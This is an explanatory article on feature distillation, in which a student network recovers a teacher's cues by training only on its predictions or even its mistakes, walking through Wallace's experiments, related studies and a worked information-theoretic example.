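# Feature distillation: how a model can recover another model's features from its predictions alone

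## Labels, teachers and students: the background

A model trained only on wrongly labelled images can classify new images far better than chance. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained one that classified about half of a ten-class test set correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing.

The wrong labels in that experiment were another trained network's mistakes. A network relies on certain cues in an image and tends to make mistakes where those cues fit the wrong class, so a new network that learns these mistakes can end up relying on the same cues. This effect is called feature distillation, in which a model comes to use another model's features by training on that model's predictions alone. The teacher is the model that supplies the predictions, the student is the model that trains on them, and the transfer set is the set of inputs that the teacher labels.

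### From logits to labels

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights used in this computation. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number.

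Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with a function known as the softmax. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it with an extra quantity T, the temperature:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class i and $q_i$ is the probability that the class receives. T is normally 1. A higher T shrinks the gaps between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so the probabilities come out flatter. Suppose that a network with three classes receives a photograph of a dog and computes logits of 6 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for car:

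| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| T = 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Dog has the largest value in both rows, and it would at any temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But the small values can change a lot. The car's share rises from about one in 460 to about one in eight.

A hard label keeps only the winning class, here "dog", while a soft label keeps the whole row of probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors call these hard and soft "targets"; *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) uses "labels", which is now just as common. In a language model, the classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hard label is the one token that the model chose, and a soft label is its full set of probabilities over the vocabulary.

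A soft label contains much more information than a hard one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean point out in *Dark knowledge*, their undated slides on the method, that a hard label over N classes constrains the student by at most log N bits on average, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. A soft label also records which wrong answers were nearly right. In an example from their paper, a network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. Similarly, a network that reads handwritten digits may give one drawing of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another drawing the reverse. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. At a temperature of 1, they have almost no effect on the student's training because both probabilities are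 so close to zero. Raising the temperature increases their effect.

### Distillation and its origin

Training one model on another's outputs began as a way to save computation. An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, is usually more accurate than any of its members but takes too much computation to run for many users. In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues, including Rich Caruana, showed that a single small model could learn to reproduce a large ensemble's predictions, a method they called model compression. They trained the small model, or student, to minimize the squared difference between its scores, or logits, and the ensemble's.

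Hinton and colleagues generalized the method in 2015 and called it distillation. The teacher computes soft labels at a high temperature. The student then trains at the same temperature to minimize the cross-entropy between its own probabilities and the teacher's, a penalty that is smallest when the two agree. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1. For a single input, the gradient of this penalty C with respect to one of the student's logits is

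$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{NT^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for class i, $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. The approximation on the right holds when the temperature is high compared with the logits and each model's logits average zero. In that limit, training simply pulls every student logit towards the corresponding teacher logit, which is what the 2006 method did. The formula also explains a standard piece of bookkeeping. The gradient shrinks with the square of the temperature, so engineers who add a second penalty for missing the true label multiply the soft-label penalty by T² to keep the two in proportion.

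A very high temperature is not always best, because it makes the student match even the strongly negative logits, which the teacher's training hardly constrained and which may be mostly noise. In one set of tests, students with 300 or more units in each of their two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

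Their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show how much information a soft label can carry. The teacher, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it trained on the true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The student gained much of the benefit of the teacher's training on images shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, even though it had not trained on shifted images itself.

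The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for that class, a constant added to the class's logit, was too low. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the value that gave the best overall result on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. In a harsher version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. That student got 47.3% of the test set wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction to the biases for those two classes.

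Soft labels also help a model learn more from a small amount of data. The slides describe a speech-recognition model that classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly. A new model trained on 3% of the data reached 57.0% with the first model's soft labels. Without them, it peaked at 44.5% and then got much worse.

Wallace's result may still surprise readers who know that a student can recognize a 3 without having trained on one, because his setting removes most of what makes ordinary distillation work. His students received only hard labels, with no small probabilities to learn from, and in the case described at the start every label was wrong. His purpose also differs from compression, which requires a student smaller than its teacher. A student used to study what predictions transmit can be just as large. Ordinary distillation has precedents for equal size. *Knowledge Distillation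 from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a "born-again" variant in which teacher and student share an architecture and the student sometimes outperforms the teacher.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Machine-learning researchers use "feature" both for something in the input and for something inside the model, and the two are easy to confuse.

In the first meaning, a feature is a cue. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the right answer, meaning that the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero. A person need not be able to see or name the cue, so a faint texture counts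 as much as a tail if it predicts the class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) notes that, strictly, a feature in this sense belongs to the classifier and describes how the classifier measures information in the input, but for convenience the paper also uses the word for the information itself. For feature distillation, the relevant definition combines the two: a feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses for its prediction.

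The second meaning comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose that the basic unit of a neural network is a direction in the activations of one layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curves at a given angle and, in a deeper layer, one that responds to dog heads in any pose. They speak of directions because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, as one in InceptionV1 does to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* describes the proposal as speculative and acknowledges that researchers disagree about it. A feature in this sense is best called an internal feature, to distinguish it from the cue.

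The two meanings are connected. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so Ilyas and colleagues treat those activations as exactly the features the network uses. This definition works well for one network, but two networks that respond to the same cue may represent it differently. For example, shuffling the neurons in a hidden layer and rearranging the weights on either side to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

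### Three strengths of the claim

To say that a student "recovers" its teacher can mean three things of increasing strength.

In the weakest kind of match between student and teacher, both give the same class, or nearly the same probabilities, to new inputs. Distillation in its original form aims only for this. Hinton and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge is best thought of as its mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights.

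A stronger claim is that the student relies on the same cues as the teacher. A teacher might recognize dogs by their collars, and a student by their snouts. The two would always agree on photographs in which every dog wears a collar and nothing else does. The difference would show only on other photographs, such as one of a dog without a collar or a cat with one. If two models agreed on every possible input, they would have to depend on the same cues, because depending on a cue means that the output changes when the cue does. But no one can check every input, and a student can have high agreement with its teacher on an ordinary test set while relying on different cues.

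The strongest claim is that the student has the same internal features as the teacher, meaning that a direction in its activations corresponds to one in the teacher's. Even perfect agreement in outputs would not establish this. In another speech experiment, Hinton and colleagues distilled ten networks into one. A single network trained normally classified 58.9% of the audio slices correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network recovered more than 80% of the ten networks' improvement over the single one, but it could not have copied its teacher's hidden layers one for one, because the teacher was ten networks, each with its own hidden layers.

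All three claims need a baseline. Two networks trained separately on the same photographs will agree on most of them because both are mostly right. Olah and colleagues also conjecture that similar internal features form in different networks, whether or not the networks have any contact. If they are right, a student could have the same curve detectors as its teacher without having got them from the teacher. A student's resemblance to its teacher is therefore evidence of transmission only to the extent that it exceeds the resemblance an independently trained network would show.

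### Where the name comes from

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to change a model's prediction. In one comment, Wallace called his results an indirect form of model distillation and wrote that the new model could "somewhat recover the features of the original model." Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Their own experiments had worked even when the two networks had different architectures, so the student could not have been copying weights. They described the effect as "feature distillation", which they explained as "getting models which use the same features as the original".

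That gloss is a claim about cues, the middle of the three strengths. The numbers in Wallace's comment are test accuracies, which are direct evidence only about outputs, so the name implied more than they could show at the time.

The name was also already in use for an engineering method that goes back to a system called FitNets. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2019) had used it that way four months earlier in *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation*, and engineers still do. The student trains on the teacher's hidden activations, and the training penalty is a distance between the two models' activations at a chosen layer, usually after a transformation that makes their sizes match. Heo and colleagues favour this method because a good teacher's outputs are so close to the true labels that copying them adds little. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge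 Distillation*, report that methods of this type now dominate the state of the art, and *DistillLens* (2026) calls them "feature-based distillation".

A search for the phrase will therefore mostly turn up work on the engineering method. That method requires access to the teacher's internals, and it produces similar internal features because training penalizes differences between them. In the effect Wallace described, the student has only the teacher's labels, so any internal resemblance would have to arise without anyone training for it.

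## Experiments that trained a model on another model's mistakes

Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples with wrong labels and found that it still did fairly well on ordinary images. Wallace's comment on their work describes three small experiments. He argued that the adversarial changes weren't necessary and that wrong labels were enough as long as they came from a trained model.

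### Photographs with only wrong labels

The first experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, horses and ships. The teacher was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. Wallace trained it for only two epochs, or passes through the 50,000 training images, after which it classified 62.5% of the training images and 63.1% of the test images correctly. Stopping this early gave him many mistakes to work with, whereas much more training would have left almost none on the training images.

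He then ran the teacher on all 50,000 training images, replaced the true labels with its predictions, and threw out every image it got right. This left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18, trained from random weights on these alone for 50 epochs, got 49.7% of the test set right.

The teacher's accuracy was 53.1 percentage points above the 10% expected by chance, and the student's was 39.7 points above it. The student recovered about three quarters of the teacher's above-chance accuracy by training only on examples the teacher had got wrong.

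Even 10% may be too high a baseline, because no photograph of a frog in the student's training set had the label "frog". A student that learned which labels went with frogs would never label one "frog".

Wallace left the photographs unaltered and removed every correct label, so neither adversarial changes nor correct labels can explain the result. But the teacher and student had the same architecture, and he reports only one accuracy figure, with no repeats from other random starting weights. He also didn't train a student on 18,768 of the teacher's predictions picked at random, right and wrong together, so we can't tell how much of the 13.4-point gap between teacher and student came from the wrong labels and how much from the smaller training set. The comment also doesn't report how often the two networks gave the same answer on the test images, especially the same wrong answer, which would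 be more direct evidence of distillation than the student's accuracy.

### Digits learned from pictures of clothing

In the second experiment, the student trained on images from a different task. The teacher was a small convolutional network that classified MNIST's handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. Wallace ran it on the training images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and kept only its hard labels, so every item of clothing was labelled with a digit. One dress, for example, was labelled "8". Wallace then trained a new convolutional network on these pictures and labels. It classified 91.04% of the MNIST test set correctly, although it had never trained on a picture of a digit.

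This rules out one possible explanation for the first result, that the mislabelled photographs still showed the kinds of object the student would later have to recognize. Here the student's only information about digits came from how the teacher had sorted the clothes.

The student's accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace normalized the clothing images by subtracting MNIST's mean from their pixel values and dividing by MNIST's standard deviation. It's unclear from the comment whether this improved the teacher's labels, the student's training or both.

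The student recovered about 91% of the teacher's above-chance accuracy before this change and 95% after it, compared with 75% in the first experiment. But digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and this student trained on the teacher's predictions for the whole clothing set, so the higher figures don't show that clothing is a better transfer set than a teacher's errors. Wallace again gives one figure for each version. It would have been useful to train another student on an arbitrary rule, such as "every dress is an 8 and every boot is a 3". If that student did badly on digits, it would show that the teacher's particular choices mattered, and not only the consistency of the labels.

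### Thirty-two points in a square

In the third experiment, Wallace placed 32 points at random in a unit square and randomly gave each point one of two labels. A small network learned all 32 labels. He then looked for adversarial examples, which here are positions within 0.12 of an original point, both horizontally and vertically, where the network's prediction flips from right to wrong. A second network, trained only on these positions and their flipped labels, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

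The flipped labels are wrong for the original points, but they match the teacher's predictions at the new positions, so they give the student information about where the teacher's boundary between the two classes lies. In Wallace's plots, the student's boundary loosely matches the teacher's.

Random labels make this a stricter test in one respect. Frogs have something in common whether or not a network has learned it, but these points follow no pattern, so the student could do better than chance on them only by using information that came through the teacher.

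The sample has only 32 points, but a network whose predictions were unrelated to the labels would get 23 or more right about one time in a hundred. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Wallace reports just one set of points and presents it as an illustration.

### The missing control

Wallace doesn't report training a student on randomly chosen wrong labels. That control would show whether the teacher's particular mistakes matter or whether any wrong labels would work, so its absence is the most important gap in the experiments, though other work fills most of it.

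Networks can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. *Who Said What* (2017) describes a network trained on 50,000 MNIST digits after each label had an 80% chance of being changed to one of the other nine. The network misclassified only 8.23% of the test set, compared with 1.01% when all the training labels were right. The right label was still the most common one for each digit, appearing on about 20% of the images, while each wrong label appeared on about 9%. Wallace's mislabelled photographs had no correct labels, so this doesn't explain how his student model learned.

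A network trained on entirely random labels learns nothing useful for classifying new photographs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10's labels with random classes. As the share approached 100%, the test error approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing. About one in ten of those random labels would have been correct by chance, so this isn't quite the right control for Wallace's experiment. But there is no obvious reason why removing the correct labels would help.

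*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) comes closer to the missing control. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then altered each training image slightly to make the network assign it to the next class in the list. He relabeled each image with that class and trained a new ResNet-18 on the altered images. He ran this experiment with two methods of altering the images. One was standard, and the other aimed to fool the original network but not ten others he had trained on the same data.

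| How Nakkiran altered the images | Limit on the change | New network's answers matching the true class | Answers matching the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | Per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Standard method | Whole image | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Fools only the original network | Per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Fools only the original network | Whole image | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the second method, the new network did much worse than chance at predicting the true classes. It had learned to recognize the objects and label each one with the name of the next class. Wallace's result might lead us to expect otherwise.

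The second method fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time, so the network did make nearly all of these mistakes. Wrong labels therefore don't always lead a student to the right classes, even when they match a trained model's own predictions. Engstrom and colleagues argued from this that having many of a model's predictions is not necessarily enough to recover the model, and that the labels must also reflect features that are useful for the task.

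A network's ordinary mistakes often reflect useful features. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) describes a method that uses these mistakes when no teacher is available. The method measures how often a network mistakes each class for each of the others and uses those proportions as soft labels.

### Later versions of the digit experiment

No published work, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have repeated any of Wallace's three experiments exactly. Several experiments closely resemble the digit experiment, including one that came before it. *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images* (2017) describes distilling a digit classifier with photographs, shapes and random noise. Some students had the teacher's architecture, and others had about 35% fewer weights.

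Three months after Wallace's comment, Menghani and Ravi (2019) reported a similar experiment on the same two datasets in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*. Their students trained on soft labels at a temperature of 1, whereas Wallace's had only hard labels. Menghani and Ravi also tested whether the teacher and student need the same architecture, using a convolutional network with about 1.12 million weights and a multilayer perceptron with about 85,000. A multilayer perceptron is a simpler design in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

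| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy on digits | Student | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.5% | Convolutional | 96.2% |
| Convolutional | 99.5% | Perceptron | 68.6% |
| Perceptron | 97.69% | Perceptron | 84% |
| Perceptron | 97.69% | Convolutional | 89.45% |

The effect therefore doesn't depend on a shared architecture, although both students did better with a teacher of their own type. The perceptron did much worse with the convolutional teacher, even though that teacher was more accurate. Menghani and Ravi suggest that the two architectures extract different features. That is plausible, but the networks also differ greatly in size, and the paper gives only one result for each pairing.

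A similar effect appeared with photographs. A CIFAR-10 teacher with 84.73% accuracy labelled images from CIFAR-100, a related collection that shares no classes with CIFAR-10. A student with the same architecture, trained on these labels, reached 79.5% on CIFAR-10.

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled variant. It reports averages over 20 random seeds, which give a better idea of how much luck is involved than Wallace's single runs. The researchers trained a teacher on MNIST and gave it extra outputs that had no role in classifying digits. They then trained a student on random noise alone, only to match those extra outputs. Finally, they tested the student on digits using its ordinary class outputs, which hadn't been part of its training.

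With a single extra output and enough noise images, the student reached about 83% accuracy. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, its accuracy levelled off at about 29%, no matter how many extra outputs the researchers added. The effect persisted when the student's hidden layers started from different random weights and when the student had a different architecture. But accuracy fell to chance when the researchers gave the student's class outputs new random weights.

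Wallace's students, by contrast, could start from entirely new weights because they trained directly on class labels and could adjust their class outputs as they learned. The results of Brockers and colleagues make it more credible that a network can learn to read digits without seeing any, but their experiments didn't test how much of this ability hard labels alone can transmit.

### Wrong answers from language models

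Language models often solve a problem by writing out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers who train one model on another's solutions usually discard those that end in a wrong answer. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained students on the discarded kind alone. Their main teacher was Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. For comparison, they trained other students on its solutions with right answers and on correct solutions written by people. The best scores for a student with 2 billion weights were as follows:

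| Test | Human solutions | Teacher's solutions, right answers | Teacher's solutions, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | none available | 36% | 16% |

The solutions with wrong answers were better training data than human solutions in all three cases where the two could be compared. On GSM8K, they were also slightly better than the teacher's solutions with right answers. On Countdown, where each calculation has to be exact, they were much worse than the teacher's right solutions, but they still raised the student's score from 0%.

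This is weaker evidence than Wallace's for learning from mistakes, because a solution with one slip can still contain many correct steps. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of the teacher's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six of them. They also had the teacher write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. A student trained only on these scored 8% on MATH, below the 12% it scored without this training. Part of the benefit also seems to come from the way models write. When the teacher paraphrased the human solutions, the student's MATH score rose from 17% to 20%.

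The teacher can be weaker than the student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student with 7 billion weights trained only on solutions with wrong answers from a teacher with 1.5 billion. The student's average first-attempt success rate across several tests rose from 30.71% to 43.77%. In another pairing, a student with 14 billion weights reached 50.28% after training on a smaller teacher's solutions with wrong answers, and 53.53% after training on those with right answers. Here too, the student could have learned from correct steps before the wrong answer, whereas Wallace's image labels had no correct part to learn from.

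## Why wrong labels can teach the right classes

Many of the cues behind a trained network's mistakes usually indicate the right class. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher that associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a photograph of a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on such labels learns the same association. Real frogs often appear against green backgrounds, so the student classifies many of them correctly, even though none of the training images labeled "frog" showed one.

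The horse appears in Wallace's comment, and the green background is an untested guess at why the teacher mislabelled it. The explanation works whatever cue caused the mistake, as long as that cue also helps classify new images. If the teacher's cues had worked only on its own training images, the student would have learned those cues and done badly on new images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to ordinary training, in which a network learns whatever features go with human annotators' labels.

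The frog example leaves out that a frog's shape was evidence against the label "frog", because Wallace kept only the teacher's errors. In a photograph of a green frog, the shape therefore conflicts with the background, which is evidence for "frog". Wallace's student did far better than chance, so the helpful cues must often have outweighed the misleading ones. A small calculation shows why we should expect this with ten classes, but not necessarily with two.

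### An example with two cues

In this made-up example, every input has two cues, A and B, and each cue points to one of ten equally common classes. Cue B always points to the true class. Cue A points to the true class 60% of the time and otherwise to one of the other nine at random. The teacher uses only cue A, so it is right 60% of the time. We then delete every input it got right. In the remaining inputs, the teacher's label always matches cue A and never matches cue B.

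Without either cue, a student faces ten equally likely labels, an uncertainty of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Cue A removes all of it. Cue B rules out only one label and leaves nine equally likely, so the information it carries is

$$\log_2 10 - \log_2 9 = \log_2 \tfrac{10}{9} = 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

The student can therefore reduce its training penalty to zero by using cue A, but using cue B alone barely reduces it. If we had kept the inputs that the teacher got right, cue B would have carried about 1.1 bits of information.

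We can also follow the training step by step. Suppose that the student computes its logit for each class by adding a weight *a* if cue A points to that class and a weight *b* if cue B does. Both weights start at zero, so the student gives each class a probability of 1/10. The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the label's, so the first step raises *a* by an amount proportional to 0.9 and lowers *b* by an amount proportional to 0.1. From then on, *a* rises at least nine times as fast as *b* falls.

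Suppose the trained student sees a new input on which both cues point to "frog". The logit for "frog" is *a* + *b*, which is above zero, and every other logit is zero, so the student answers "frog". When the cues disagree, it follows cue A, as the teacher does. The student therefore gives the same answers as the teacher and is right 60% of the time, even though all its training labels were wrong.

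With two classes, however, a wrong label from the teacher is always the opposite of the truth, so cue B determines the label as completely as cue A does. The two weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and *a* + *b* stays at zero. The student then has to guess when the cues agree, and it repeats the teacher's error when they disagree. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student will be right about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The outcome is also unstable. If cue A is slightly easier to learn, the student will match the teacher, but if cue B is slightly easier, the student will learn the reversed rule and get every input wrong.

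| Number of classes | Information in cue A about the label | Information in cue B about the label | First push on cue A compared with cue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 9 to 1 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits | 99 to 1 |

Wallace's experiment with 32 points had two classes, and his student still beat chance. But the true labels were random, so the student had no general cue to the true class that it could learn in reverse. He had also moved each point to a position where the flipped label matched the teacher's prediction.

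### What changes with real images

Real errors are spread less evenly over the wrong classes than the example assumes. An image classifier is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. The more the errors for one class concentrate on another, the more the true class tells you about the label. If each class's errors were split evenly between two others, cue B would carry 2.32 of the 3.32 bits. If each class's errors all went to one other class, and no two classes shared the same one, cue B would carry all 3.32.

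In Nakkiran's experiments, every image had the label of the next class in the list, so recognizing the object was enough to predict the label, as in the two-class example. This explains why his new network learned the next-class rule when the altered images contained no other useful cue. With the standard method of altering images, the altered cues competed with the object.

The example also assumes that both cues are equally easy to learn and that the teacher ignores cue B. Wallace trained his teacher for only two epochs, so it probably relied on cues that a ResNet-18 learns quickly, which would help the student learn them too. A real teacher would also use a frog's shape to some extent. But the student trains only on images where the teacher's combined cues led to the wrong answer, so it may learn too little about the teacher's most reliable cues. This could explain part of the gap in accuracy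 between Wallace's student and its teacher.

This conflict didn't arise when the student learned digits from pictures of clothing. A dress isn't a digit, so the student had no true digit to learn to avoid.

### Random errors

Random errors have a different effect because nothing in the input predicts them, and the true class can remain the most common label. This is how the digit classifier in *Who Said What* kept its test error to 2.29% when half of the labels were wrong and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. According to the paper, a network can outperform its teacher in this way only if the teacher's errors are random.

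The paper also estimates how much information such labels carry. A correct label carries 2.3 nats of information about the true digit (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while a label with an 80% chance of being wrong carries 0.044 nats. By this measure, 60,000 of the noisy labels should carry as much information as about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

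If every label were random and wrong, each would carry 0.15 bits about the true class, more than twice the 0.06 bits (0.044 nats) in a label that is wrong 80% of the time. But each label would only rule out one class. A good learner would therefore give the true class the lowest probability and divide the rest among the other nine, so its top answer would almost never be right. Someone who knew that all the labels were wrong could still find the true class by picking the one with the lowest probability.

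Wallace didn't report a control in which a student is trained on randomly chosen wrong labels. If the reasoning is right, that student would do no better than chance and perhaps worse, so his student's 49.7% must have come from the particular mistakes the teacher made.

Random labels stop being informative when 90% of them are wrong if there are ten classes, but at 50% if there are only two. Above 50%, two-class labels match the reversed rule more often than the correct one. The theory in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) accordingly requires a corruption rate below one half in one adversarial setting.

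Random label errors can also average out when nobody added them on purpose. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes a classifier trained on labels from an existing crop map, the Cropland Data Layer. Human reviewers agreed with 69.3% of the places the map marked as cultivated and 86% of those the classifier marked. The paper's explanation is that the map's isolated errors followed no pattern, so the classifier couldn't learn them. The classifier would have learned a mistake that the map made consistently for a whole type of land cover, and the data can't rule out that this happened.

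Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent errors. Their model chooses among named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. It reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. They then replaced some of the labels, either with a random wrong option or with the wrong option that the model most often confused with the right one.

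| Share of labels replaced | Kind of error | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | 0.2 points |
| 20% | Random | 3.4 points |
| 40% | Random | 8.7 points |
| 20% | Most confusable option | 7.4 points |

Consistent errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same rate. Khan and Misri attribute this to the wrong labels being consistent with each other. But they didn't test a fixed wrong option chosen at random, so the extra damage could come from the errors being consistent, from the options being easy to confuse, or from both. They also used the test examples to identify the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the difference, and each figure comes from a single run.

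### How classifiers reproduce systematic errors

A network can learn the pattern of errors in its training labels quite precisely. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reduced CIFAR-10 to two labels, "animal" and "object", and changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". They trained a network until it fitted every training label. On new images, it labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects and made few extra errors on other animals, although none of its labels distinguished cats from dogs. In another test with all ten classes, they kept half of each class's labels and changed 20% to one other class and 30% to another. The network's answers on new images had nearly the same proportions.

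They propose a general rule, which they call feature calibration. Let L be any way of sorting inputs into groups that the same type of network could learn accurately from the same amount of data, such as cats and dogs or images with and without grass. Write y for the label and f(x) for the trained network's answer to an input x. The conjecture is that

$$(L(x),\, f(x)) \;\approx\; (L(x),\, y)$$

The network gives each label to about the same share of each group as the training data did, even if it gives the label to the wrong members. For example, AlexNet, an early image classifier, gets the exact class right only 56.5% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but it can tell dogs from other things with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that, under a stronger form of this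 property, the mismatch between a two-class model's confidence and its accuracy will be similar on training data and new data.

Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture, under a mild condition, for a simple method that gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 30% of the cats in the training set have the label "object", about 30% of new cats will be closest to one of them. They suspect that neural networks also label inputs according to similar training examples, but they haven't proved it. The conjecture also has exceptions. The errors on cats didn't appear in a simpler network that couldn't tell cats from dogs, a network that stopped training before it had fitted the wrong labels, or a group of networks that chose its answer by vote.

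These exceptions help explain when random errors average out. A network that fits every training label also reproduces random errors, at about the rate they occur in its training data. The digit classifier trained with 80% wrong labels had a much lower error rate than that, probably because it was too small to memorize them. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies networks that fit noisy labels exactly and obtains stronger guarantees when the errors are unrelated to the input than when they are arbitrary.

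Feature calibration is compatible with Wallace's result because the conjecture applies only to new inputs of the same kind as the training data, which here would be images that the teacher gets wrong. For those images, it predicts that a student trained without correctly labelled frogs should almost never label a new frog "frog". Wallace tested his student on all the test images, and the teacher was right about most of them. In the two-cue example, the student can be right only on images that the teacher gets right.

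### When a teacher's labels are as good as true ones

A teacher's errors sometimes barely reduce the student's accuracy. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a ResNet-18 teacher on 5,000 or 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and had it label new images. They then trained one ResNet-18 on these labels and another on the same number of true labels. When each was trained on at most half as many images as the teacher, the two networks did about equally well on the test set. With many more images than that, the network trained on true labels did better.

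The student therefore has to have less data than the teacher. Across a wider range of training-set sizes, the student's error seemed to depend only on the size of the smaller training set, whether that was its own or the teacher's. Nakkiran and Bansal describe these experiments as preliminary, since they cover only one dataset and one architecture, and the limit of one half is what worked in practice.

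A likely reason is that a teacher with more data mostly mislabels images that would have misled the student anyway. This also explains why the result doesn't contradict Khan and Misri's finding that consistent errors are harmful. They changed the labels of randomly chosen examples to a similar class, whether or not those particular examples resembled it. A trained teacher labels a cat as a dog when it processes something in that particular photograph as doglike. Its wrong label therefore fits cues that the student is likely to learn, so the student doesn't have to memorize an exception.

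A student can also surpass its teacher. When a more capable model does this by learning from a weaker one's labels, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a student can correct its teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors elsewhere. Wallace's experiment is almost the reverse, because his student had only mistakes to learn from and had to fit them to learn anything.

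Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simple mathematical model in which the student learns easy features from the teacher and gets harder ones from its own earlier training. This could apply to a language model with extensive pre-training, but not to Wallace's students, which started from random weights. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, consider a teacher whose labels are close to random guesses, and find that a strong student generalizes under some conditions but ends up guessing too under others.

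### Shared features and shared mistakes

A student that makes the same mistakes as its teacher may have learned the teacher's features, but separately trained networks also have a lot in common. Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of identical networks on separate sets of images and found that the two agreed about as often as each was right. If both had 50% accuracy, for example, they would give the same answer about half the time. This rate of agreement is a useful baseline for a student and teacher with similar accuracy.

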